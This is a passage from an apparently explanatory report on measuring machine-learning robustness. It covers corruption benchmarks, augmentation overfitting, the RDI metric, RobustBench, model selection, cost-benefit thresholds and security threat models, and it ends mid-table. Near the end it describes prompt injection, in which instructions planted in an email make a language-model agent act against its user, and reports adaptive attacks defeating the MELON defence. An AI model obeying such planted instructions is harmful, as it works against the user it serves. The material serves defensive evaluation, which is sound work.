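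A breakdown can also locate a weakness inside the model. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that under noise and fog, robust features become scarcer in the deeper layers of a network. A developer who knows this might adjust those layers instead of retraining the whole network.

### Cheap, sensitive and comparable

Developers test many versions of a model, so a slow metric is of little use to them day to day. Cohen and colleagues' certificates took 110 seconds per picture. At that rate, certifying 10,000 pictures would take almost 13 days.

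The metric must also detect small improvements, since most changes to a model bring only small ones. Testing both versions on the same pictures makes this much easier. Suppose a new version corrects 300 of the old version's errors on 10,000 pictures but makes 200 new ones, a net gain of one percentage point. The typical sampling error of that gain is about 0.2 points. With a different set of 10,000 pictures for each version and accuracy near 80%, the sampling error would be almost 0.6 points, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

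Some metrics can't show early progress. If a strong attack defeats every version of a model on every picture, robust accuracy stays at 0% even as the developer improves the model. The average size of the smallest harmful perturbation would still rise.

A developer can compare scores between versions of a model only if the test stays the same, even in details that seem trivial. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, note that corrupting an image in memory can give different results from loading the corrupted image from a compressed file. They also trained the same network five times with each of several methods. With one method, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs, so a half-point difference between two versions may be due to chance.

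Comparing scores from different teams is even riskier. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, but *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase.

### How a metric fails once a developer optimises it

A developer who selects versions of a model by one number will sometimes find a version that improves the number but isn't a better model. The gap between performance on ordinary and changed data is especially easy to shrink without improving the model. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys and embroideries. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that was adversarially trained, meaning it learned from pictures altered to fool it.

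| Error rate | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 points |

Adversarial training closed more than a fifth of the gap, yet the model made more mistakes on both sets.

Absolute accuracy on the changed data avoids that problem, but training on the test corruptions themselves still inflates it, as happened with LAION-C. *Suppress and Diversify* calls data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated or recoloured pictures, a dominant approach to corruption robustness. Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of the augmentation so that they don't inflate the score.

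Mintun and colleagues found that this precaution is not enough. In a small experiment, they trained models on pictures with one kind of alteration each and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen. Models trained on geometric changes did much better than one trained on clean pictures, but models trained on colour changes did not. The training method overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and slightly shifted copies look like a blur when overlaid.

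To measure such resemblance, they described each alteration by the average change it causes in the internal values of a trained network. They then measured the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 alterations sampled from a training method. They used the closest alteration rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When they mixed two kinds of alteration in training, error on one kind stayed low until that kind had almost disappeared from the mix.

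Researchers trained models on all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested each model on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the corruptions, the rank correlation between a model's error and the distance from its training alterations to the corruption was above 0.6, so models generally made fewer mistakes when they had trained on alterations more similar to the corruption. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

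This suggested that gains on ImageNet-C might not extend to other kinds of corruption. Mintun and colleagues therefore created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, choosing them so that a network with standard training would perform about equally well on both sets. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Gain over standard training on each |
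|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of the training pictures, and it lost almost all its advantage. AugMix, which combines many simple alterations, kept more than half. (The model in the last row came from another team with its own training settings, so augmentation may not account for all of its gain.)

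Five other models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, with changes ranging from 3.4 points fewer errors to 1.1 points more, so the new set was not simply harder. Similarity to the corruptions can't explain every decline, because a method that repaints training pictures in the style of artworks also did worse on the new set, although its pictures do not look much like any of the corruptions.

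### Keeping some test conditions hidden

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentation with ordinary learning, treating the alterations used in training as training data and the corruptions as test data. By this analogy, ImageNet-C's 15 types of corruption are only 15 test examples, and developers have been tuning their methods on them. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend holding back whole types of corruption, not just some of the images.

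In Mintun and colleagues' results, the error rates of AugMix and Patch Gaussian differ by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-C, which gives a developer no reason to prefer AugMix. On the dissimilar set, AugMix leads by 4.2 points. Hidden conditions help only if they differ enough from the ones used for tuning. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied extra corruptions for tuning alongside ImageNet-C, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the test corruptions.

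Hiding test conditions mainly hurts the developer's ability to diagnose failures. If glare is one of the hidden conditions and the developer sees only an overall result, the developer can't tell that glare is the problem. If someone reveals it, the developer can fix it, but glare is no longer a hidden test. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which this can happen repeatedly. The development team trains a model, then tests it on a verification set prepared independently of the training data. If the model fails, the team goes back to collecting data or to training. Each time, the team can learn something about the verification set, so it will eventually need new conditions.

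A small hidden set also gives unstable results. When Mintun and colleagues left out two of their ten new corruptions, the error rates for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard training. Nearly all of the two methods' remaining advantage had come from those two corruptions. A team with only a dozen conditions can't hide enough of them to get stable results without losing much of its ability to diagnose faults.

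The same choice arises with text. A developer might train a language model on questions with typing errors, then test it on questions with other typing errors and on questions transcribed from speech, which were held back from training. A gain on both would be better evidence of general robustness than a gain on typing errors alone.

### Do the gains carry over to real changes?

Mintun and colleagues tested only artificial conditions. Taori and colleagues had found that techniques that helped with artificial blur and noise mostly gave little effective robustness on natural pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this with four new datasets, but their results were mixed.

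Some gains did carry over. On 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, every technique that had helped on ImageNet-C helped again. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and AugMix together cut ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. DeepAugment alters the internal values of an image-processing network, then passes each training picture through it to produce odd but recognisable copies.

For another test, the researchers used images of storefronts from Google Street View. They trained models to recognise the type of business from 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each additional test set changed only one factor, either the camera, the year or the country.

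| Error rate | Same conditions | Old camera | 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

Changing the camera or the year hardly affected the error rate, but moving to France roughly doubled it, whichever augmentation method the researchers used. They point to differences in architecture and shopfront design, which distorting North American pictures does not reproduce. A developer with these results should probably collect pictures of French storefronts. An average over the changed sets would have hidden the increase in France. Larger models or broader training data might have done better, but the researchers tested only augmentation because they could keep each copy of the dataset for just 30 days.

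A fourth dataset contains photographs of clothing that differ in the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. AugMix raised the average score under changed conditions from 55.1 to 57.3 and the score under the original conditions from 77.6 to 80.4. The model improved in general, but the drop in its score when conditions changed did not shrink; it was 22.5 points before AugMix and 23.1 after.

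Mintun and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the conflict with Taori and colleagues. Perhaps gains on artificial changes carry over to real ones only when the changes are similar, and the two teams used different sets of both. The results for blur and France fit this explanation well, although neither team tested it directly.

### Improving one metric and not the others

Changes in the data are only one of a developer's concerns. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) compared five properties across 521 models, 287 of which they trained themselves. The models identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or breast cancer in tissue images.

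| Property | How they scored it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on new data from the same source |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy |
| Calibration | How closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy |
| Detection of foreign inputs | How well the model's outputs separate its own kind of data from unrelated images |

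For most pairs of properties, R² was below 0.2, so one score was a poor guide to the other. However, robustness to shift was correlated with better calibration on all three tasks, and ordinary accuracy was weakly correlated with lower adversarial robustness. The researchers had first subtracted the average for each group of techniques, so these figures describe differences between models built in similar ways. A single technique could still improve several properties at once.

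Several techniques had narrow effects. Only adversarial training consistently produced large gains in adversarial robustness, and it tended to lower ordinary accuracy slightly. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing its answers, improved calibration and little else. Methods designed to improve robustness to shift by making a model rely on patterns common to all groups in the data did not do so consistently.

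Three approaches helped more broadly. Corso and colleagues averaged the five scores, each from 0 to 1, and compared the best model from each approach with the best ordinary model.

| Approach | Average gain in overall score | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the outputs of several models | 0.12 | Everything except detection of foreign inputs |
| Ordinary data augmentation | About 0.08 | Everything except ordinary accuracy |
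| Fine-tuning a model already trained on other data | About 0.08 | Mainly robustness to shift, calibration and detection of foreign inputs |

These figures may mislead because comparing only the best models favours approaches with more models to choose from. They are also averages of five scores, so, as with the four-condition mean, a gain of 0.4 in one property and none in the others would produce the same 0.08. Corso and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by reporting each property separately.

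CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the study, also concludes in its summary that if improvements on one metric often leave others unchanged, they may leave unmeasured properties unchanged too, including performance in actual use. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that has improved under blur and noise will also resist attack, and has to test that separately.

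### A quick substitute for an attack

Testing against attacks is slow because each input needs its own search for a change that fools the model. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Robustness Difference Index, a metric that needs no attacks. It is based on the idea that a model is harder to fool if it groups inputs of the same class tightly and keeps the classes far apart.

The tester runs ordinary inputs through the network and records a list of numbers for each one from a layer near the end. The tester groups these lists by the class the model predicts and finds the centre of each group. Two averages follow. The distance within classes, IntraD, is how far inputs lie from the centre of their own group. The distance between classes, InterD, is how far the group centres lie from their common centre. The index is

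RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

It runs from −1 to 1. For example, an InterD of 10 and an IntraD of 4 give an RDI of 0.6.

Song and colleagues report that RDI took an average of 4.43 seconds across six networks. The times they list for a standard attack on those networks average about 118 seconds, which makes RDI about 27 times faster. Their reported attack average of 133.39 seconds would make it 30 times faster. The speedup was about 33-fold for the slowest network to attack and only about threefold for AlexNet, the quickest. Even a threefold speedup could matter to a developer who tests every version.

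RDI also ranked the five to seven networks in the same order as their accuracy under attack on five image datasets and one speech dataset. For images, that accuracy was an average over four attacks. The results for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, show the extent of this agreement.

| Network | RDI | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.124 | 12.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.158 | 14.1% |
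| ResNet50 | 0.356 | 16.6% |
| ResNet101 | 0.372 | 18.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.388 | 20.1% |
| DenseNet161 | 0.393 | 21.7% |

RDI ranks the networks in the right order, but the differences in RDI aren't proportional to the differences in accuracy under attack. Between MobileNetV2 and ResNet50, RDI rises by 0.2 and accuracy under attack by 2.6 points. Between the last two networks, RDI rises by less than 0.01 and accuracy under attack by 1.6 points. A developer therefore can't tell from a change in RDI how much accuracy under attack has improved.

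These networks also differ in design, whereas a developer mostly compares versions of one network. The closest evidence comes from comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions of the same networks. Almost all the adversarially trained versions had a higher RDI, as they should. But Song and colleagues do not list how those versions performed under attack, so it isn't clear whether a larger rise in RDI went with a larger gain in robustness.

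A more basic limitation is that RDI depends only on how a network processes unaltered inputs. Two networks that produce the same internal values for every test picture get the same RDI, even if one changes its answer after the slightest alteration. RDI's agreement with attack results is therefore an observed pattern among the networks tested and may not hold for others. Other predictors that take little compute have fallen short before. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined measures meant to predict how well networks do on new data of the same kind. None reliably predicted the direction of change in every setting, although some did well in most, and averages had concealed some of the failures.

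RDI is reasonable as a first filter. A developer with forty versions of a model could calculate it for all of them, then attack the best five and a few others to check that the ranking holds. Song and colleagues also suggest building RDI into training, so that training raises it directly. That is much riskier, because training could tighten the groups without making the model harder to fool. RDI would no longer be an independent check, so the developer would have to judge the result by attacks.

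## What does a system designer need when choosing a model?

A system designer chooses among finished models, often from different suppliers, and needs to know how they would rank in the planned system. Published scores may not show this, because suppliers can test under very different conditions.

| Illustration (invented suppliers) | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 62% | 51% |
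| Largest change to any colour value | 4 of 255 levels | 8 of 255 levels |
| Attack | One quick attack | Four attacks in turn |
| Test pictures | 1,000, chosen by the supplier | 10,000, from a public set |

Supplier 1's model has the higher score, but it was tested against smaller changes and a weaker attack, so the designer can't tell from these figures which model is more robust.

Differences like these can outweigh the differences between models. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points when the ImageNet test pictures were replaced with new ones. The choice of attack can matter even more. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) retested a model whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. A standard set of attacks reduced it to 18.5%, and running one of those attacks from 30 random starting points instead of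 one reduced it to 7.4%.

### RobustBench and its limits

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers that Croce and colleagues created to give every model the same test. In its best-known rankings, an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR pictures and up to 4 on ImageNet pictures. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that the model still classified correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves rather than rely on developers' results.

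Some robustness benchmarks accept only models that standard attacks can test properly. A model must always give the same answer for the same image, its outputs must generally respond to small input changes, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. These rules make the scores more trustworthy but exclude some candidates. A designer considering randomized smoothing, for example, has to test it separately.

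The protocol doesn't standardize how models resize and crop ImageNet pictures. Croce and colleagues treat this preprocessing as part of a model's design, although they concede that the attacks are then "not fully comparable". Preprocessing can also affect a ranking by accident. When Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from their test on corrupted ImageNet pictures in May 2022, the top two models swapped places.

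RobustBench is also ageing. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 models in RobustBench's four rankings of robustness to attacks, the newest from 2024. Sources also differ on which model leads. Bunzel puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the project's software page puts it second, with 73.10%. This is probably because RobustBench records both the AutoAttack result and the lowest result from any attack. Bunzel used the first, and older entries on the software page match the second. On ImageNet, the software page separates the top two models by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test pictures. A designer should treat models this close as tied.

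A more serious limit is that a model's rank for robustness to attacks may be a poor guide to its accuracy under other conditions. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model was 74.4% accurate, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training did help on average across all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, but someone choosing a model for a roadside camera in a foggy valley would need to know its accuracy in fog.

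The ranking also makes it hard to tell how much accuracy a model loses by being robust. If a robust model is 84% accurate on clean pictures, the designer needs to know whether an ordinary model of the same design would have scored 86% or 94%. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related design and found that the robust models were less accurate on clean pictures by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the ranking. About half of the comparisons used a related design. With exact matches alone, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ordinary models' scores came from other teams with their own training methods, so some of the gap may be unrelated to robustness. A supplier who has trained both versions can give a more reliable figure.

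RobustBench is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. Many of its models are free to download, so the designer can test them on pictures from the planned system, with its preprocessing.

### Models that tie on the test set

Suppose a supplier trains the same network three times on the same data, changing only the random starting values.

| Illustration (invented models) | Test set | Dim rooms | Old cameras |
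|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 95.0% | 88% | 79% |
| Second run | 95.1% | 78% | 90% |
| Third run | 94.9% | 84% | 85% |

A designer can't use the test set to choose among these models, yet a clinic with dim rooms would do much better with the first. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score don't determine a single model, so training can produce many models that tie on the test set but differ on stress tests, which measure performance under deliberately changed conditions.

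The Camelyon17 models fit this description. They were equally accurate at the familiar hospitals but differed by up to 45 points at a new one. The spread was smaller in Mintun and colleagues' repeated training runs.

Because of underspecification, a designer has to test the exact model that will go into the system. A good result for another model trained the same way is weaker evidence, even if both have the same name and test score. If the supplier retrains the model, the designer should repeat the stress tests, because the retrained model could have a new weakness even if its test score is unchanged.

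### The selection rule can decide the winner

Training usually produces many versions of a model, and someone has to pick one. In the next illustration, two training methods each produce two versions, and the planned system is for a new hospital.

| Illustration (invented models) | Familiar hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Method G, version 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Method G, version 2 | 92% | 83% |
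| Method H, version 1 | 93% | 76% |
| Method H, version 2 | 91% | 78% |

If each supplier submits the version that does best at the familiar hospitals, H beats G at the new hospital by 76% to 70%. If each instead submits the version of the same model that does best at the new hospital, G beats H there by 83% to 78%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied this problem for methods that learn from several sources of data and aim to do well on a new one. Researchers had compared such methods using different datasets, networks and selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three selection rules. When they carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, it matched the state of the art across all the datasets. They concluded that a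 method without a selection rule is incomplete, because nobody can use it without one.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes a large performance gap between models chosen with data from the new source and models chosen with data from the training sources. Models with high validation accuracy on the training sources often did poorly on the new one. The paper attributes this to misleading clues that appear in both the training and validation data, so models that rely on those clues score well in validation. DomainBed's procedure does not let the selector use data from the new source, which may be why many methods score lower on DomainBed than in their original papers.

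A designer should ask which data the supplier used to choose the version it is offering. If the supplier used the published test data, the score is probably too high. The designer may be able to choose better than the supplier by comparing versions on a few hundred labelled pictures from the new hospital. The final performance estimate should then come from a separate set.

### When is the more robust model worth its cost?

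Even a fair test may not produce a clear winner. Of the three classifiers introduced earlier, model A is the most accurate on clean pictures (95%, compared with 88% for model B), and B is the most accurate on corrupted ones (82%, compared with 80% for A). Model C's accuracy drops the least between clean and corrupted pictures, but it is less accurate than B on both, so the designer can discard it if only these two conditions matter.

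The choice between A and B depends on the share of pictures that will be corrupted. If that share is q, the expected accuracies are

A: 0.95 − 0.15q

B: 0.88 − 0.06q.

A and B are equally accurate when 0.07 = 0.09q, where q is the fraction of pictures that are corrupted, so B is more accurate only if over 78% of the pictures are corrupted. Few systems would face that much corruption, so by this measure A is the better choice for most designers.

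This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that an error on a corrupted picture costs five times as much as one on a clean picture, perhaps because corrupted pictures mostly come from remote clinics where patients are harder to call back. With the cost of an error on a clean picture as the unit, the expected costs per picture are

A: 0.05(1 − q) + 5 × 0.20q = 0.05 + 0.95q

B: 0.12(1 − q) + 5 × 0.18q = 0.12 + 0.78q.

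B is now the cheaper choice when q is above 41%. The break-even share keeps falling as errors on corrupted pictures become more expensive.

| Cost of an error on a corrupted picture, relative to a clean one | B is better if the corrupted share exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 7% |

The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a general rule for such choices. It compares an original model with a "hardened" version that is meant to resist manipulated inputs. The cost of hardening is the usefulness lost on normal inputs, and the benefit is the usefulness gained on manipulated ones. If q is the probability of manipulation, hardening is worthwhile when

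benefit > ((1 − q)/q) × cost.

Switching from A to B loses 0.07 and gains 0.02, which gives the same break-even point of 78%. If errors on corrupted pictures count five times as much, the gain rises to 0.10 and the break-even point falls to 41%.

The Software Engineering Institute also defines robustness as usefulness under manipulation divided by usefulness without it. This ratio equals one minus the relative drop, so it also ranks C first, and the cost-benefit rule is the better guide for choosing a model.

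The rule needs a value for q, which designers often don't know. The Institute suggests repeating the analysis for a range of probabilities, which may be enough to choose a model. If errors on corrupted pictures are five times as harmful as other errors, and the designer is confident that between 5% and 30% of pictures will be corrupted, A is the better choice across that range. A fixed q is harder to justify for deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can decide how often to attack.

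The result is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If B's true advantage on corrupted pictures were 1 point instead of 2, the break-even share with equal costs would rise from 78% to about 88%. If it were 4 points, the share would fall to 64%. A test on 1,000 corrupted pictures could easily be off by that much, so the designer needs a larger test when q is likely to be near the break-even share.

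### Performance that is too low to be useful

Expected accuracy increases with every correct answer, but a system may be worthless below a certain level of accuracy. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, give the example of a program that reads handwriting to sort mail. It saves labour as long as its error rate is 5% or lower. Above that, its mistakes outweigh the labour it saves, and it no longer matters whether the rate is 10% or 20%.

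Their metric therefore counts performance as zero wherever it is below a threshold τ. If a(δ) is accuracy under perturbations of size δ, and D is the size at which accuracy first falls below τ, the expected viable performance is

∫ a(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to D.

This is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where the model stops being useful. Models P and Q from the earlier illustration have the same total area, but their areas differ once a threshold is applied.

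| Illustration: expected viable performance | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Threshold of 40% | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| Threshold of 80% | 0.98 | 0 |

Q never reaches 80% accuracy, so it scores zero at the higher threshold.

McCoppin and colleagues found a similar effect with real models. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three trained on perturbations of different sizes. The ordinary classifier scored highest with a threshold above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, the one trained on the smallest perturbations did best, and at lower thresholds, training on larger perturbations gave better results. A designer who needs high accuracy may therefore have little use for a model trained to resist large perturbations, because its gains come at perturbation sizes where accuracy is already too low.

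A threshold can also change the choice between A and B. Suppose the hospital has no use for a classifier that is less than 81% accurate in a given condition. A's 80% accuracy on corrupted pictures then counts as zero, so its expected viable performance is 0.95(1 − q). B passes in both conditions, so its expected viable performance is still 0.88 − 0.06q. B is now the better choice once 8% of the pictures are corrupted, compared with 78% before. If the threshold were one point lower, at 80%, A would also pass in both conditions and the figure would return to 78%.

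That jump is a weakness of the metric, since few systems become useless at an exact percentage. McCoppin and colleagues plan to study softer thresholds. They also offer default thresholds for designers who have none of their own, but the default for a task with 1,000 classes is an accuracy of 1.7%, which is too low for almost any real system. The threshold should come from the application's costs, as in the mail example. Tracing the whole curve also requires a separate attack at each of many perturbation sizes, which is practical for a shortlist of three or four models but slow for fifty.

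### Why a system can be more or less robust than its model

Other parts of a system can catch a model's errors. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to do this in aircraft, trains and cars. A monitor can check whether inputs still resemble the training data and raise an alarm if they don't. The system can then switch to a simpler controller that performs less well but has stronger safety guarantees.

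A hospital could use a monitor to send difficult pictures to a specialist. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of corrupted pictures and, by mistake, 5% of clean ones, and the specialist reads 95% of all flagged pictures correctly.

| Illustration: accuracy | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 95% | 80% |
| Model B alone | 88% | 82% |
| Model A with handover | 95% | 93.5% |
| Model B with handover | 88.4% | 93.7% |

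With handover, A is the better choice unless more than 97% of the pictures are corrupted, because the specialist reads most of the corrupted pictures, where B does better. But that gives the specialist a lot to read, about 305 of every 1,000 pictures if 30% are corrupted. The calculation also assumes that the models do as well on the corrupted pictures the monitor misses as on corrupted pictures in general, which the designer would have to check. Delseny and colleagues warn that such monitors are still a research topic and that their reliability is not guaranteed.

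A simpler monitor might send the specialist any picture on which the model's confidence is low. This can work badly with adversarially trained models, whose confidence Croce and colleagues found to be lower than their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the two was 21 points for the adversarially trained models and 4 points for the ordinary one. If the monitor used a confidence limit that suits the ordinary model, it could send the specialist far too many pictures. Rescaling the confidence values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

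Another option is redundancy, which means running several models on the same input. Two models can reveal an error by disagreeing, and with three, a majority vote can correct an error made by one. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly on 20% of corrupted pictures, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 10.4%. If all three fail on the same pictures, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and the system uses three times the computation. Delseny and colleagues call such shared failures common mode faults and suggest reducing them with different training data, types of model or sensors, but add that it is hard to show that machine-learning models are different enough. Croce and colleagues' results support this concern, since pixel changes that fooled one robust network often fooled others too.

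A system can also fail more often than you would expect from its model's score. Delseny and colleagues consider a program that misses one obstacle in 1,000. If a car meets an obstacle every minute in the city, the program fails 0.06 times per hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle per hour, it fails about once every 1,000 hours. The model is equally accurate in both places, but it could meet a safety requirement set in failures per hour in the countryside and not in the city.

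### Choosing a language model for an agent

Errors add up fastest when each step depends on the one before. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and running programs. Suppose an agent's task takes 20 steps, any uncorrected error ruins it, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

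| Illustration (invented models) | One step, tidy pages | One step, messy pages | Whole task, tidy pages | Whole task, messy pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model J | 99% | 95% | 82% | 36% |
| Model K | 98% | 97% | 67% | 54% |

J's 4-point drop on a single step becomes a 46-point drop on the whole task. On single steps, K is better when more than a third of pages are messy, but on whole tasks, if each task's pages are either all tidy or all messy, K is better only when more than 45% of tasks are messy.

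Real agents can sometimes notice and correct an error. If J corrected half of its errors on messy pages, it would complete 60% of those tasks, more than K's 54%. Single-step tests would not measure this ability, so the designer should run whole tasks in the planned system.

The candidates need the same instructions, tools and step limit, just as image classifiers need the same preprocessing. The designer can then change one condition at a time, for instance by rewording the instructions, rearranging a web page or making a tool return an error. The designer should run each task several times and count harmful failures separately from harmless ones. An agent that stops and asks for help when a payment page looks unfamiliar has failed to finish the task, but it has done its user much less harm than one that pays the wrong person.

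## What does a security assessor need to measure?

A security assessor can't weight conditions by how often they occur, as a system designer can, because an attacker chooses the condition. Suppose a retinal model reads photographs correctly under 999 of 1,000 small alterations. Someone who wants diseased eyes to pass as healthy needs only the remaining one, and can use it on every photograph. The assessor's usual measure is therefore the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves the goal.

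### How a threat model fixes the metric

An attack success rate has no meaning until the assessor specifies a threat model, which defines what counts as an attack and what counts as success. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides NIST's vocabulary for threat models, which covers the stage of a system's life at which an attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), a survey, uses similar headings and divides the goals into three kinds of damage. Each kind needs a different count, as eye screening illustrates.

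| Attacker's goal | In eye screening | What the assessor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: get a case past the system | A diseased eye gets a clear result | Share of diseased eyes that the attacker can pass off as healthy |
| Availability: make the system useless | Healthy eyes set off false alarms | Share of healthy patients whom the system flags during the attack |
| Privacy: learn something secret | The attacker finds out whose photographs the developer used | Share of those patients whom the attacker identifies |

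A model that flagged every eye as diseased would be immune to the first attack, but its false alarms would make it useless even without an attacker. The assessor therefore learns little about an attacker's chances of achieving other goals from a low success rate for one.

The goal also determines which wrong answers count. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted an attack on an ImageNet classifier as successful only if the model gave a particular wrong answer, chosen at random beforehand. They thought counting any wrong answer would be less meaningful, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman hardly matters. But a developer who claims that a model is secure has to show that an attacker can't cause any wrong answer.

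The attacker's capability is harder to specify, because an assessor who limits the size of a change must first choose how to measure size. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) proves that this choice can decide the result. In a simplified version of its example, each input contains the correct answer three times, encrypted with three different keys, and the keys are so long that the model has room for only one. The attacker can alter one of the three copies. If the developer knows in advance which copies the attacker cannot alter, the model can store the key to one of those and always answer correctly. If the attacker chooses after training, they alter the copy that the model reads, and the model is always wrong. A model large enough to store all three keys could take a majority vote and resist every such attack.

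This is an artificial problem, and the proof doesn't show that real image classifiers behave the same way. But it gives an assessor good reason to test kinds of change that the developer did not prepare for.

### What the assessor is allowed to see

An attacker may have white-box access (full knowledge of the model), black-box access (working only from the outside) or grey-box access, which falls between the two. An assessor can imitate only an attacker who has the same access as the assessor or less. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of AI Models* (Chen, 2021), a NIST workshop talk, describes what three kinds of tester can do.

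| Tester | Access | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The whole system | White-box attacks adapted to this model |
| Inspector | Part of the system, with some of the implementation unknown | White-box or grey-box attacks that are not adapted to the model |
| End user | Inputs and limited feedback | Black-box attacks, using the model's scores, only its final answers, or no answers at all |

Chen also describes four levels of robustness. The first is performance on test sets prepared in advance, such as blurred pictures. The second is performance against the worst changes of one kind, the third against several kinds, and the fourth against any change. A claim such as "the model resists attack" could refer to any of the last three levels and any of the three testers, so a report needs to state the level and the tester.

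Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MELON, which protects language-model agents from prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action again. Attacks succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time with none.

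A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack is always at least as strong. If a test shows the reverse, the test is at fault. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined had an accuracy of 80% under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under altered pictures that had been made to fool a different model. The 80% was therefore too high, whatever the true figure. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

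- a simple one-step attack does better than one that improves its changes over many steps
- random changes fool the model where a directed search finds nothing
- attacks still fail when the attacker may change the picture without limit
- a larger allowed change does not raise the success rate.

An assessor can look for these signs in a developer's own results before designing a single attack.

### Why developers' own figures have failed

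In three large studies, researchers retested published defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works.

| Study | Defences tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
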